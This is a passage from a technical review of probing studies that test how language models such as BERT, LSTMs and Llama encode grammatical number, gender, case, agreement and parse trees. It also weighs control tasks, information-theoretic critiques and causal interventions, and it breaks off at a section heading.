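Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest survey of a word's own features in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the number of English nouns or the case of Hungarian nouns, which has 18 values. Each task had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, and no target word appeared in both. They probed two multilingual models trained to fill in hidden words, mBERT and the larger XLM-RoBERTa. Their main probe had one small hidden layer and read a weighted mix of all the model's layers, but they report that linear probes did about as well.

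For comparison, they trained a small LSTM from scratch on the same 2,000 sentences, which it read letter by letter. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Letter-by-letter LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nouns | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 |
| Gender of nouns | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 |
| Case of nouns | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 |
| Number of verbs | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
| All 247 tasks | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |

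The LSTM had seen no text beyond the probing data, so it must have learned mostly from word endings, yet it came within two points of both pretrained models on verb number. A probe's 96% on that task is therefore weak evidence of what a language model learned in training. The pretrained models' advantage is larger for gender and case, especially in the Slavic languages, where one ending can stand for several combinations of features.

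Acs and colleagues also replaced the target word with a mask symbol, so the probe could use only the model's hidden state at the masked position. Average accuracy fell to 75.8% for mBERT, 80.0% for XLM-RoBERTa, and 60.2% for the LSTM. With the word hidden, the probe has to recover the feature that the context requires, which is similar to predicting the number of an upcoming verb. Accuracy fell little for the gender and number of adjectives, which agree with a noun elsewhere in the sentence, whereas probes for verb features depended almost entirely on the verb's own form.

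Of the agreement features, case depends most on the rest of the sentence. German nouns rarely show their case, which appears on the article, and probes identified it with only 72.9% accuracy from mBERT and 80.7% from XLM-RoBERTa. The word before a German noun contributed more to the probe's success than the noun itself. In Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, where the noun's ending marks case, hiding the neighbouring words made hardly any difference.

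Some of what these probes find carries over between languages. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) trained probes on mBERT in seven languages and applied them, without further training, to six others, including Arabic, Yoruba and Tagalog. The probes recognised nouns well in the new languages, but not adjectives.

### Inflection from the bottom layer to the top

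BERT and its relatives are small by current standards. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended probing to 25 models, from BERT to open models of seven and eight billion parameters such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They ran treebank sentences in six languages through the models and trained two probes at every layer. One predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. The other predicted its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" for both "walks" and "walked"). The table shows the accuracy of linear probes for English, in per cent, at five depths.

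| Model | Property | Bottom | A quarter up | Halfway | Three quarters up | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| | Lexeme | 86 | 77 | 67 | 56 | 51 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Inflection | 94 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| | Lexeme | 98 | 93 | 87 | 83 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| | Lexeme | 86 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 75 |

Probes can recover a word's inflection from every layer, but they recover its identity, or lexeme, less accurately in later layers. This decline is steep in BERT and smaller in the larger models. Results were similar in Chinese, German, French and Russian. In Turkish, accuracy stayed between 80% and 90% for inflection but dropped from 95% to 25% for lexemes. Li and Subramani also probed two models at successive stages of training, and inflection was already easy to recover at the earliest stage.

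They suggest that models retain grammatical features because these constrain the form of upcoming words, but lose word identity as the hidden states take in more context. They also suggest that part of the difference may only reflect how hard the two tasks are, since a probe for lexemes has to choose among a very large number of dictionary words and a probe for inflection among a handful of categories.

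The high accuracy in the lowest layers needs cautious interpretation, since a token's state there contains very little context. Li and Subramani do not state that they kept test words out of training, and their figures suggest that many words occurred in both sets. As a check, they trained probes to predict labels that they had randomly assigned to word forms. At the bottom of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were right about 87% of the time, compared with 91% for real inflection. A probe can only guess at the random label of a word it was not trained on, so these probes must have learned the labels of individual words. A quarter of the way up the model, accuracy had fallen to about 46% for random labels but risen to 97% for real inflection. The evidence for a feature shared across words is therefore much stronger in the middle and upper layers than at the bottom.

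The inflection probe's 97% accuracy covers tense and adjective degree as well as number, so it is not an accuracy for number alone. Li and Subramani also shifted hidden states from one inflection towards another, but they tested only whether this changed the probe's prediction, not whether it changed what the model would write next.

### A direction for grammatical gender

Gender is a useful contrast to number because a model has to learn it noun by noun. Spanish *luna* takes feminine articles and adjectives, though nothing about the moon is feminine. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) looked for a single direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in the final layer of four BERT-type models. They used about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for lifeless things, with half of each set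 masculine and half feminine.

Grammatical gender was hard for them to isolate because it is entangled with ideas about men and women. If texts describe the moon as soft and the sun as strong, a direction computed from those texts will mix grammar with stereotype. They therefore scored a direction on two criteria. Removing it from the hidden states should close the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that were not used to compute it, but leave most of the gap between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*, where gender distinguishes men from women.

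The difference between the two class averages did best, closing 93% of the gap for inanimate nouns and preserving 82% of the gap for occupations. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, reached 77% and 80%. Xiao and Li conclude that gender behaves like a shift of the feminine nouns as a group relative to the masculine ones. This comes closer to showing a shared direction than finding a boundary between the two classes would.

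Xiao and Li also compared short neutral template sentences with sentences from Wikipedia and recommend the templates. Their results only partly support this. The templates closed slightly more of the gap for inanimate nouns in all six combinations of language and model, but Wikipedia sentences had a better combined score in three. They also adjusted the templates' articles to fit each noun, so the state for *luna* could have picked up gender information from the *la* next to it, and the direction may partly reflect the article.

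### Tracking the verb's number through a sentence

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) was the earliest of these studies to track the number of an upcoming verb word by word. Giulianelli and colleagues examined the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word. It had two layers of 650 units. At each word, each layer produced a hidden activation, a memory cell, and three gates that regulate what the cell keeps. They collected all these values at every word of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, labelled them by whether the main verb was singular or plural, and trained one probe for each of the ten components.

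They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM had preferred the right verb form and sentences where it had preferred the wrong one, and the probes were less accurate on the latter. In the upper layer's memory cell, their accuracy, averaged over the words of a sentence, was 91% when the LSTM was right and 65% when it was wrong. In the lower layer it was 76% and 58%.

Giulianelli and colleagues next trained a separate probe for each position between subject and verb and tested it at all the other positions. A probe trained at the subject did poorly on the words after it, even though probes trained on those later words could decode the subject's number. Probes trained between the subject and the verb transferred well to one another. They infer that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, one around the subject and a more durable one that carries it forward. In sentences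 where the LSTM got agreement wrong, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor it fell below chance, which suggests that the attractor's number had replaced the subject's.

The probing results are evidence about binding, because the verb's number persists past an intervening noun of the opposite number when the LSTM succeeds and is often lost when it fails. They are weaker evidence about abstraction, because the LSTM encodes number differently at the subject than on the words after it, so no single direction represents plural throughout the sentence.

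Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to change the LSTM. They stopped it right after the subject, had the probes predict the verb's number, and shifted the hidden activation and the memory cell slightly so that the probes' error shrank. For a probe like the one in the worked example, with *y* = 1 for plural and a step size η, the shift is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

Suppose the state after a plural subject is (−1, −0.5), and the probe wrongly classifies it as singular because it estimates the probability of plural as *p* = 0.27. With η = 0.5, the step size they used, the new state is (−0.78, −0.21) and the estimate rises to 0.35. The probe still classifies the state as singular, but less confidently. After this update, the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

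The LSTM's accuracy on the test of Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense ones. Because the correction used the right answer, the gain doesn't show that the LSTM itself got better at agreement. But a small shift in the probe's direction changed the verb several words later, which would be unlikely if the LSTM didn't use that direction. Probing alone can't show such use. The net gain was a third of the errors on natural sentences and a sixth on nonsense ones, so many errors remained. Experiments that reverse the grammatical number recorded in the hidden states are a stricter test.

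### Detecting agreement errors

Probes can also be used to detect whether a verb in a sentence is wrong, rather than which number it needs. In *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to mark each word of a sentence as correct or as an agreement error. They trained the probes separately on 1,936 sentences from essays by learners of English and on the same number from Wikipedia editors' corrections. They then tested them on sentences built from templates with various constructions, such as "The farmer near the parents smile".

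The table gives the F1 score at each model's best layer. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a probe misses errors or flags correct words. A rule that marks every verb as an error scores 0.43.

| Model | Training objective | Learner essays | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | spot words that another model has replaced | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERT | fill in hidden words | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | fill in hidden words | 0.80 | 0.70 |
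| XLNet, both directions | predict words in sequence | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| XLNet, left to right | predict words in sequence | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | predict the next word | 0.45 | 0.48 |

ELECTRA's lead is unsurprising because its training resembles the task. The contrast between the models that fill in blanks and the autoregressive ones, which predict words in sequence, is more interesting. Reading direction doesn't explain it, because XLNet did poorly even when it could use context on both sides of a word. Davis and colleagues suspect the training objective, but they also note that the models learned from different texts. The objective is a plausible cause because GPT-2 is trained to predict the word after "smile", and recording that "smile" was a mistake may help little with that.

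In BERT, the probes did no better than the crude rule in the first five layers, then improved toward the top layer, where they scored highest. We would expect this if the subject's number takes several layers to reach the verb. To see whether the probes had just learned particular wrong verbs, Davis and colleagues removed all sentences with the test verbs, apart from "to be", from the Wikipedia training data. BERT's score fell by about 0.05 in some layers with the smallest training set and did not fall with larger ones. The signal was thus common to different verbs, but it was less stable across kinds of text and constructions. Probes trained on Wikipedia did worse for every model except GPT-2. BERT's probes did well on most constructions, but RoBERTa's lost accuracy on sentences with prepositional phrases and some kinds of relative clause.

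### Grammatical sentences as a region of their own

Two studies from 2026 show that the failure of the GPT-2 probes in 2022 does not hold for autoregressive models in general. This matters because most current chatbots descend from such models. Both studies trained probes on autoregressive models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones of all kinds, including those with agreement errors. Both also had to rule out that their probes merely detected improbable sentences. A low sentence probability can mean that a sentence is unlikely rather than ungrammatical, which is why minimal pairs are necessary, and a probe could easily have the same weakness.

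Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained logistic probes on six models with one to nine billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. The probes learned to tell originals from damaged copies using the hidden state of the last token, usually the full stop. None of the damage was aimed at agreement, yet on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement pairs the probes preferred the grammatical sentence in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The models' own probabilities, averaged per token, favoured it in 79% to 88%. On pairs with words like "herself", the probabilities were slightly better than the probes in all six models.

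Probes have a larger advantage over probability when the sentences are not in matched pairs. If we draw one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random from the agreement items, the grammatical one gets the higher probability about 60% to 64% of the time and the higher probe score 76% to 86% of the time.

The training data of this probe does not separate grammar from probability, because a shuffled sentence is improbable as well as ungrammatical, so the tests have to separate them. Wang and colleagues tried the probes on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probes were clearly worse than the models' probabilities at picking the more plausible sentence, as a detector of grammar should be. Across sentences, probe scores and probabilities were only weakly to moderately correlated, with coefficients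 from 0.09 to 0.47. Adding the probability to the probe as an extra input brought no consistent improvement. This result is ambiguous, because a second probe could estimate the probability fairly well from the hidden states alone, so the grammar probe may already have had access to it.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, broke the link between grammaticality and probability in the probe's training data. They tested 25 autoregressive models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including four sizes of GPT-2. They used a very simple probe, the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one experiment, they computed this difference from the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical sentences and the least probable fifth of the grammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should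 then have ranked new sentences the wrong way round, but average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points, and in some models it rose.

This argument leaves open the possibility that the probe might be responding to how unexpected the wrong verb is. A sentence's total probability depends heavily on its length and on rare words, so an ungrammatical sentence can be probable as a whole and still contain one very unexpected word. Li and Kim's experiments on plausibility are some evidence against this explanation, since implausible words are unexpected too. When all the test sentences were implausible, accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical ones fell by only about one point. Probes for grammaticality also rarely worked on contrasts such as true versus false or plausible versus implausible, succeeding on about 11% of those combinations, compared with 56% when they were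 applied from one grammatical contrast to another.

A probe counted as successful if it reliably beat probes with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, which is a modest standard. In the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes were right about 67% of the time in English, where chance is 50%. The signal was much stronger in large models. When Li and Kim computed the direction from example sentences in the linguistics literature and tested it on BLiMP, it succeeded on 13% of the 67 sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. The GPT-2 result of 2022 is more consistent with these findings than it first seems, because a faint signal can beat shuffled labels and still be far too weak to identify the wrong verb in a sentence.

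For 40 BLiMP sets, Li and Kim could also locate where the signal appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", for example, the error occurs at "likes". Probes at the word before the error did not detect a violation, but probes at the error itself succeeded in every model, so the hidden states encode the violation as soon as it occurs.

Probes transferred broadly between grammatical phenomena. Li and Kim computed a direction from each of the 40 sets and tested it on all the others, so a probe built on words like "anybody" was also tested on verb agreement. Excluding pairs of sets from the same phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only four points at the error and two at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon, by 14 points at the error and about 7 at the end, so part of the signal is specific to the kind of violation.

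Transfer between languages depended on the model. Wang and colleagues tested their English probes on six other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did in all six, scoring 0.83 against 0.66 in Swedish and 0.67 against 0.58 in Chinese, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. Li and Kim found that in two Llama models, English directions worked nearly as well as directions found in the language itself, for languages including German, Hebrew and Mandarin. English directions worked much less well in Qwen3 4B and an early OLMo model.

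This breadth limits what the direction can show about symbolic structure. The direction extends to new constructions, but it is not a feature of agreement, because it responds to a misplaced "anybody", a shuffled phrase and a wrong verb form alike, without identifying the type of error. The model must have processed the number of the subject and verb earlier to react to "The key to the cabinets are", and Li and Kim leave open how it places a sentence on one side of the boundary or the other.

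## What a successful probe does and does not establish

A linear probe on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B identifies a word's inflection correctly about 97% of the time. Part of that accuracy may come from the probe's own training rather than the model's. The sentence already determines the inflection, so it is also unclear what the model has contributed. And a model can have information in its hidden states without using it. Experiments have addressed each of these doubts, some more convincingly than others.

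### Labels the probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by itself by also training each probe on a control task, in which the labels have nothing to do with grammar. For grammatical number, we would toss a coin for every word in the vocabulary and label it A or B, so that "keys" might become A, "cabinet" also A and "dogs" B. Every occurrence of "keys" would then have the label A, whatever the sentence. We would train a probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict these labels. Plural nouns would no longer share a label, so the probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

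Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Take two probes for number, with invented figures in per cent:

| | Real labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 97 | 85 | 12 |
| Probe 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |

Probe 2 gets fewer words right, but its result is easier to interpret. It does little better than chance on arbitrary labels, so most of its 90% accuracy must come from something that plural nouns share. Probe 1 is good at memorising, so its 97% may come from a shared feature, memorised words or both.

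Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. Their probes predicted part-of-speech tags from a set of 45, some of which distinguish singular from plural nouns.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

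The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and over twenty points on the random one. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", it also often tagged "Systems" as a plural name, though the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden states encoded "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and that the probe combined them. If so, the probe computed the category "plural name", which the model had not computed.

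Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4, probably because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. Probes on that network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the trained second layer, but with a selectivity of 20.6.

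*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6 even though its LSTM had learned nothing, so that selectivity must come from the word vectors underneath. A selective probe therefore does not prove that a model has inferred anything from context.

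Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because it is part of knowing a language, as with the gender of Spanish nouns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The probe got 74% of random part-of-speech labels right, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study concludes that the premise of control tasks may be wrong, since hidden states might contain what a probe needs to predict random labels.

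Probes for agreement can avoid much of this dispute by testing on words that were not in the probe's training data, as Acs and colleagues did. When the same words appear in both training and test data, a control task is worth running. Li and Subramani's check with random labels is effectively one. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply a selectivity of about 4 at the bottom of the model and about 51 a quarter of the way up.

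Memorising words is only one shortcut a probe might take, and a control has to match the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in two models of seven and eight billion parameters, attached the random labels to positions instead of words, to test the suspicion that probes were exploiting a hidden state's position in the text. For a probe that predicts the number of an upcoming verb, the main suspected shortcut is relying on the noun next to the verb, so the test sentences need attractors.

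### Information that was already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also raised the more radical objection that if probing measures how much information hidden states contain about grammar, we know the answer before we train a probe.

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *T* be the property, such as the subject's number, and *R* the hidden states. Then

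$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the number beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains once we know the hidden states. If half of all subjects are plural, *H*(*T*) is one bit. The sentence *S* settles the matter, since anyone who knows English can see that "the key to the cabinets" is singular, so the sentence contains the whole bit. The model computes *R* from *S* and from nothing else. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that computation cannot add information about *T*:

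$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about the subject's number as the sentence does, if BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. That is a safe assumption for long lists of continuous numbers, and it means one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The sentence contains one bit about the subject's number, so the hidden states do too, as would those of a network with random weights, normally. A perfect probe would therefore show that English sentences contain this information, but it would teach us nothing about BERT.

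So the worry about probes learning the task is misplaced, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because a weaker one only underestimates the information. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states yielded more information in only five of eleven languages, and always by less than 9%. For grammatical relations such as "subject" and "object", they yielded more in all eleven, but the largest gain was 12%, in English.

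Some of the estimates for parts of speech were below zero, which would mean that BERT's states contained less information than a plain word vector. In theory that is impossible, because a BERT state identifies its word. The probes had too little training data to extract everything. In practice, then, probing measures how much a particular probe can extract from a particular amount of data, which varies from one representation to another, rather than how much information is present. Pimentel and colleagues grant this and recommend that researchers work on a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

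This reply to the objection works well for agreement. The text "the key to the cabinets" contains the subject's number, but extracting it requires identifying the subject. If a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at "cabinets" gives "singular", the model has already extracted the number.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states of 1,000 nouns, half of them singular, and one has to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label costs one bit, or 1,000 in all. With a probe trained on the labels already sent, a label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs

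$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}$$

so confident correct predictions are cheap. At *p* = 0.95 the cost is 0.074 bits.

Suppose the probe reaches that level after 100 labels with one model's hidden states and after 500 with another's. For the first model, the message takes 100 bits for the first 100 labels and about 67 for the other 900, a total of 167. For the second, it takes 500 plus 37, or 537. Both probes end up equally accurate, but encoding the labels for grammatical number takes about three times as many bits with the second model. In another version of the method, the message also includes the probe's parameters, so a large probe that memorises the labels makes the message longer. Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity, and Voita and Titov report that description length makes such tuning unnecessary.

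Description length still depends on the kind of probe, and the model itself may never extract a feature that a probe can extract easily.

### Parse trees in the hidden states

The probes discussed so far recover a property of a word or a sentence. Agreement also depends on a relation between words, and the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tests for such relations. It is based on a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" is linked to "moves" as its subject, "cat" to "mouse", and "by" to "cat". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "mouse" and "moves" and 2 for "cat" and "moves", although "cat" is right next to "moves" in the sentence.

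The probe is a matrix *B* that is the same for every sentence. Its estimate of the tree distance between words *i* and *j* is

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B\,(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

that is, the squared distance between their hidden states after *B* has stretched, shrunk or discarded some directions. Training adjusts *B* until these estimates are as close as possible to the distances in a treebank. To get from distances to a tree, researchers choose the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links.

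Small errors in distance can produce the wrong tree. Suppose the estimated distances are 1.0 between "mouse" and "moves", 0.9 between "cat" and "moves", and 1.4 between "mouse" and "cat". The tree with the smallest total distance links the verb to both nouns, so it no longer shows which noun is the subject.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes, and an extended version that also predicts the type of each link, on the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and on BERT-large. They tested the probes on 80,000 constructed sentences. When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the extended probe tended to link the verb to both the subject and the noun in the phrase, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones.

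Distance alone accounted for much of the probes' loss of accuracy. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where no other noun could be mistaken for the subject, accuracy on the link between subject and verb had dropped by about 40 percentage points once three words separated them. Accuracy also fell for links deep inside the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that one cause is the probes' training data, where most links join neighbouring words. They also allow that the models may store trees in a form no linear probe can read, or may not represent them accurately.

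The probes unexpectedly did worse when a nearby noun had the same number as the subject, although people and models choosing a verb are misled by attractors, which differ from the subject in number. The probes seem to link a verb to any noun that could be its subject, and a mismatch in number helps them rule one out. They also made more errors when the verb was in the wrong form. The tree that a structural probe extracts is therefore partly a product of agreement, which makes it hard to use as evidence that the model first builds a tree and then uses it to determine agreement.

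The probes found far more correct links than either the raw hidden states or a baseline that uses only word order. A word's predictability made little difference, so the probes weren't simply relying on common word combinations.

### Does a better tree go with better agreement?

If models use their trees to choose verbs, those with more accurate trees might be expected to choose better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. For each model they trained a structural probe, a variant constrained to make memorising less likely, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. They ran the probes on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and computed how well the share of correct links predicted the models' accuracy on the minimal pairs, across all 32 models.

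In the table, R² is the share of the variation in agreement accuracy across models that the probe score accounts for. An adjustment for the small number of models can push it slightly below zero. The slope is the change in agreement accuracy for each one-unit increase in probe score.

| Probe | All of BLiMP, R² | Subject–verb agreement, R² | Subject–verb agreement, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
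| Constrained structural | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Which word each depends on | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.21 |

None of these relationships is statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, models with better trees tended, if anything, to do slightly worse. The structural probes predicted accuracy only for words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, with R² values of 0.27 and 0.36. Agarwal and colleagues distrust that result because they also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, which involves no syntax, and its scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, an unrelated probe is likely to predict accuracy on some test by chance.

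They also compared the probe and the model on individual sentences from the hardest sets, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", where the relevant link is between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four sets they examined, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. That is about what we would expect if the two were unrelated. For instance, if the probe finds the link in half the sentences, the two would match 50% of the time by chance, however accurate the model is.

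Agarwal and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that the lack of predictive power makes it pointless to ask whether models use these trees. The models' BLiMP scores are close together, so a probe has little variation to predict. A whole-tree score also counts many links that have nothing to do with agreement, such as the one between "every" and "waiter". Analyzing single links avoids that problem, but Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probe often misses the link between a subject and its verb when another noun stands between them. The model may well have represented that link. Agarwal and colleagues do establish that a structural probe's score is poor evidence of how well a model handles agreement. They did not test probes for number, so their study has no direct bearing on those.

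*Derivational Probing* (2025) examines at which layers a syntax tree forms instead of how accurate it is. The study trained structural probes on a weighted mix of BERT's layers up to a given one, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the tree. The expected layer is the average layer of improvement. For example, if the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at layer 1 and to 0.8 at layer 2, then stays there, the expected layer is 1.5. BERT built phrases such as "the brilliant architect" in lower layers and connected the main verb to its subject and object in higher ones. In GPT-2, both happened at about the same depth.

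The study then tested agreement on 1,000 pairs like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes". BERT-base chose correctly in 984 and BERT-large in 983. In the few failures, BERT-base tended to connect the verb to its subject too early, and BERT-large too late. BERT-large connected the two around layer 5 in one success and around layer 12 in one failure. The study infers that there is a best time for building the overall structure.

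This is a hypothesis more than a finding, because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two sets point in opposite directions. The failures given as examples are also odd. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", both nouns are plural, so no attractor explains why BERT preferred "avoids". Late or early trees may be a symptom of whatever went wrong in these sentences rather than its cause.

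### Decodable and removable

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and observing the model's output. Comparing scores cannot show this. In a large language model, nobody knows for certain which variables the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task whose required variables they knew.

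Their models, tiny transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer, learned to continue strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". After "([{", the only valid closing bracket is "}", because the most recently opened bracket must close first. A model that predicts closing brackets correctly must find that bracket, just as a model that predicts verbs must find the subject. Two other quantities describe the nesting: the depth, which is the number of brackets still open, and the distance between two brackets in the tree. The models were right at least 98% of the time on pairs ten or more positions apart.

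Probes could recover all three quantities, though not equally well. The most recent open bracket was recoverable without error. Estimated depth had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth, and estimated distance only 0.35 with true distance. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the probes had found. If *P* projects a hidden state onto those directions, the new state is

$$h' = h - Ph$$

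Removing depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, the table shows the loss in accuracy on the original task, in percentage points, next to the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The hidden states had 64 entries.

| Directions removed | Found by the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

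By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues prevented a closing bracket's position from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs in the harder versions dropped by 97 points. Blocking a random connection instead reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

The models do seem to use distance when computing attention, even though they did not need the probe's directions in their hidden states. Attention compares a query vector computed from the current token with key vectors computed from earlier ones. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from these vectors, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from a normal value near 1. One possible reason the directions were not needed in the hidden states is that the probes were trained on the output of the last layer, and by then the model had already used attention to find the bracket.

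Sharma and colleagues also tested the same kind of model on a small version of subject–verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns were randomly singular or plural, and a final marker where the model had to give the verb's number. Four models, trained from different random starting points, were over 99% accurate however many phrases intervened. A probe recovered the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, including on sentences unlike those in its training set. A probe for the number of intervening nouns failed completely on such sentences. In three of the models, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model used both layers, and blocking this attention in both had the same effect.

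They describe this as the same distinction between what is decodable and what is needed. The evidence for agreement is weaker because the results do not include an experiment that removes the direction for the subject's number. Blocking the connection shows that the verb's number depends on information from the subject's position, and that information is most likely the subject's number. The count of intervening nouns, which no rule of agreement uses, might be decodable but unnecessary.

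### Which inferences hold

A linear probe's success on unfamiliar nouns remains good evidence of an abstract number feature. To conclude that training produced the feature, we also need to compare the result with a baseline, such as an untrained network or a small model that sees only the spelling. Some of these baselines come surprisingly close to the probe's accuracy on the trained model.

The inference is firmer when a probe reads the coming verb's number at an attractor, because the attractor can't supply the answer, and neither can memorised phrases if the sentences are varied. The claim is about where the model has put the information and in what form, so the data-processing inequality does not undermine it.

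Failed probes support weaker conclusions than successful ones, partly because a probe may have learned a misleading shortcut from its training data, as structural probes can with the distance between words. Even the best-controlled probe does not show whether the model uses the feature.

Belinkov's 2022 critique *Probing Classifiers* made this last point prominent, and also stressed the need for controls and the risk of mistaking properties of a dataset for properties of a model. Graichen and colleagues counted 24 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and nine in 2023, and think growing awareness of the method's limits may explain the fall. The timing fits this explanation, but researchers were also turning from BERT to autoregressive models in those years. Probes are still used within other methods, which their review classifies separately because those methods also intervene on the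 model's internal values.

Interventions rely on probes to find the direction to change, and they inherit some of the probes' problems. In a 2021 study cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues erased information that a probe had identified. This changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

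## Changing the number encoding and watching the verb

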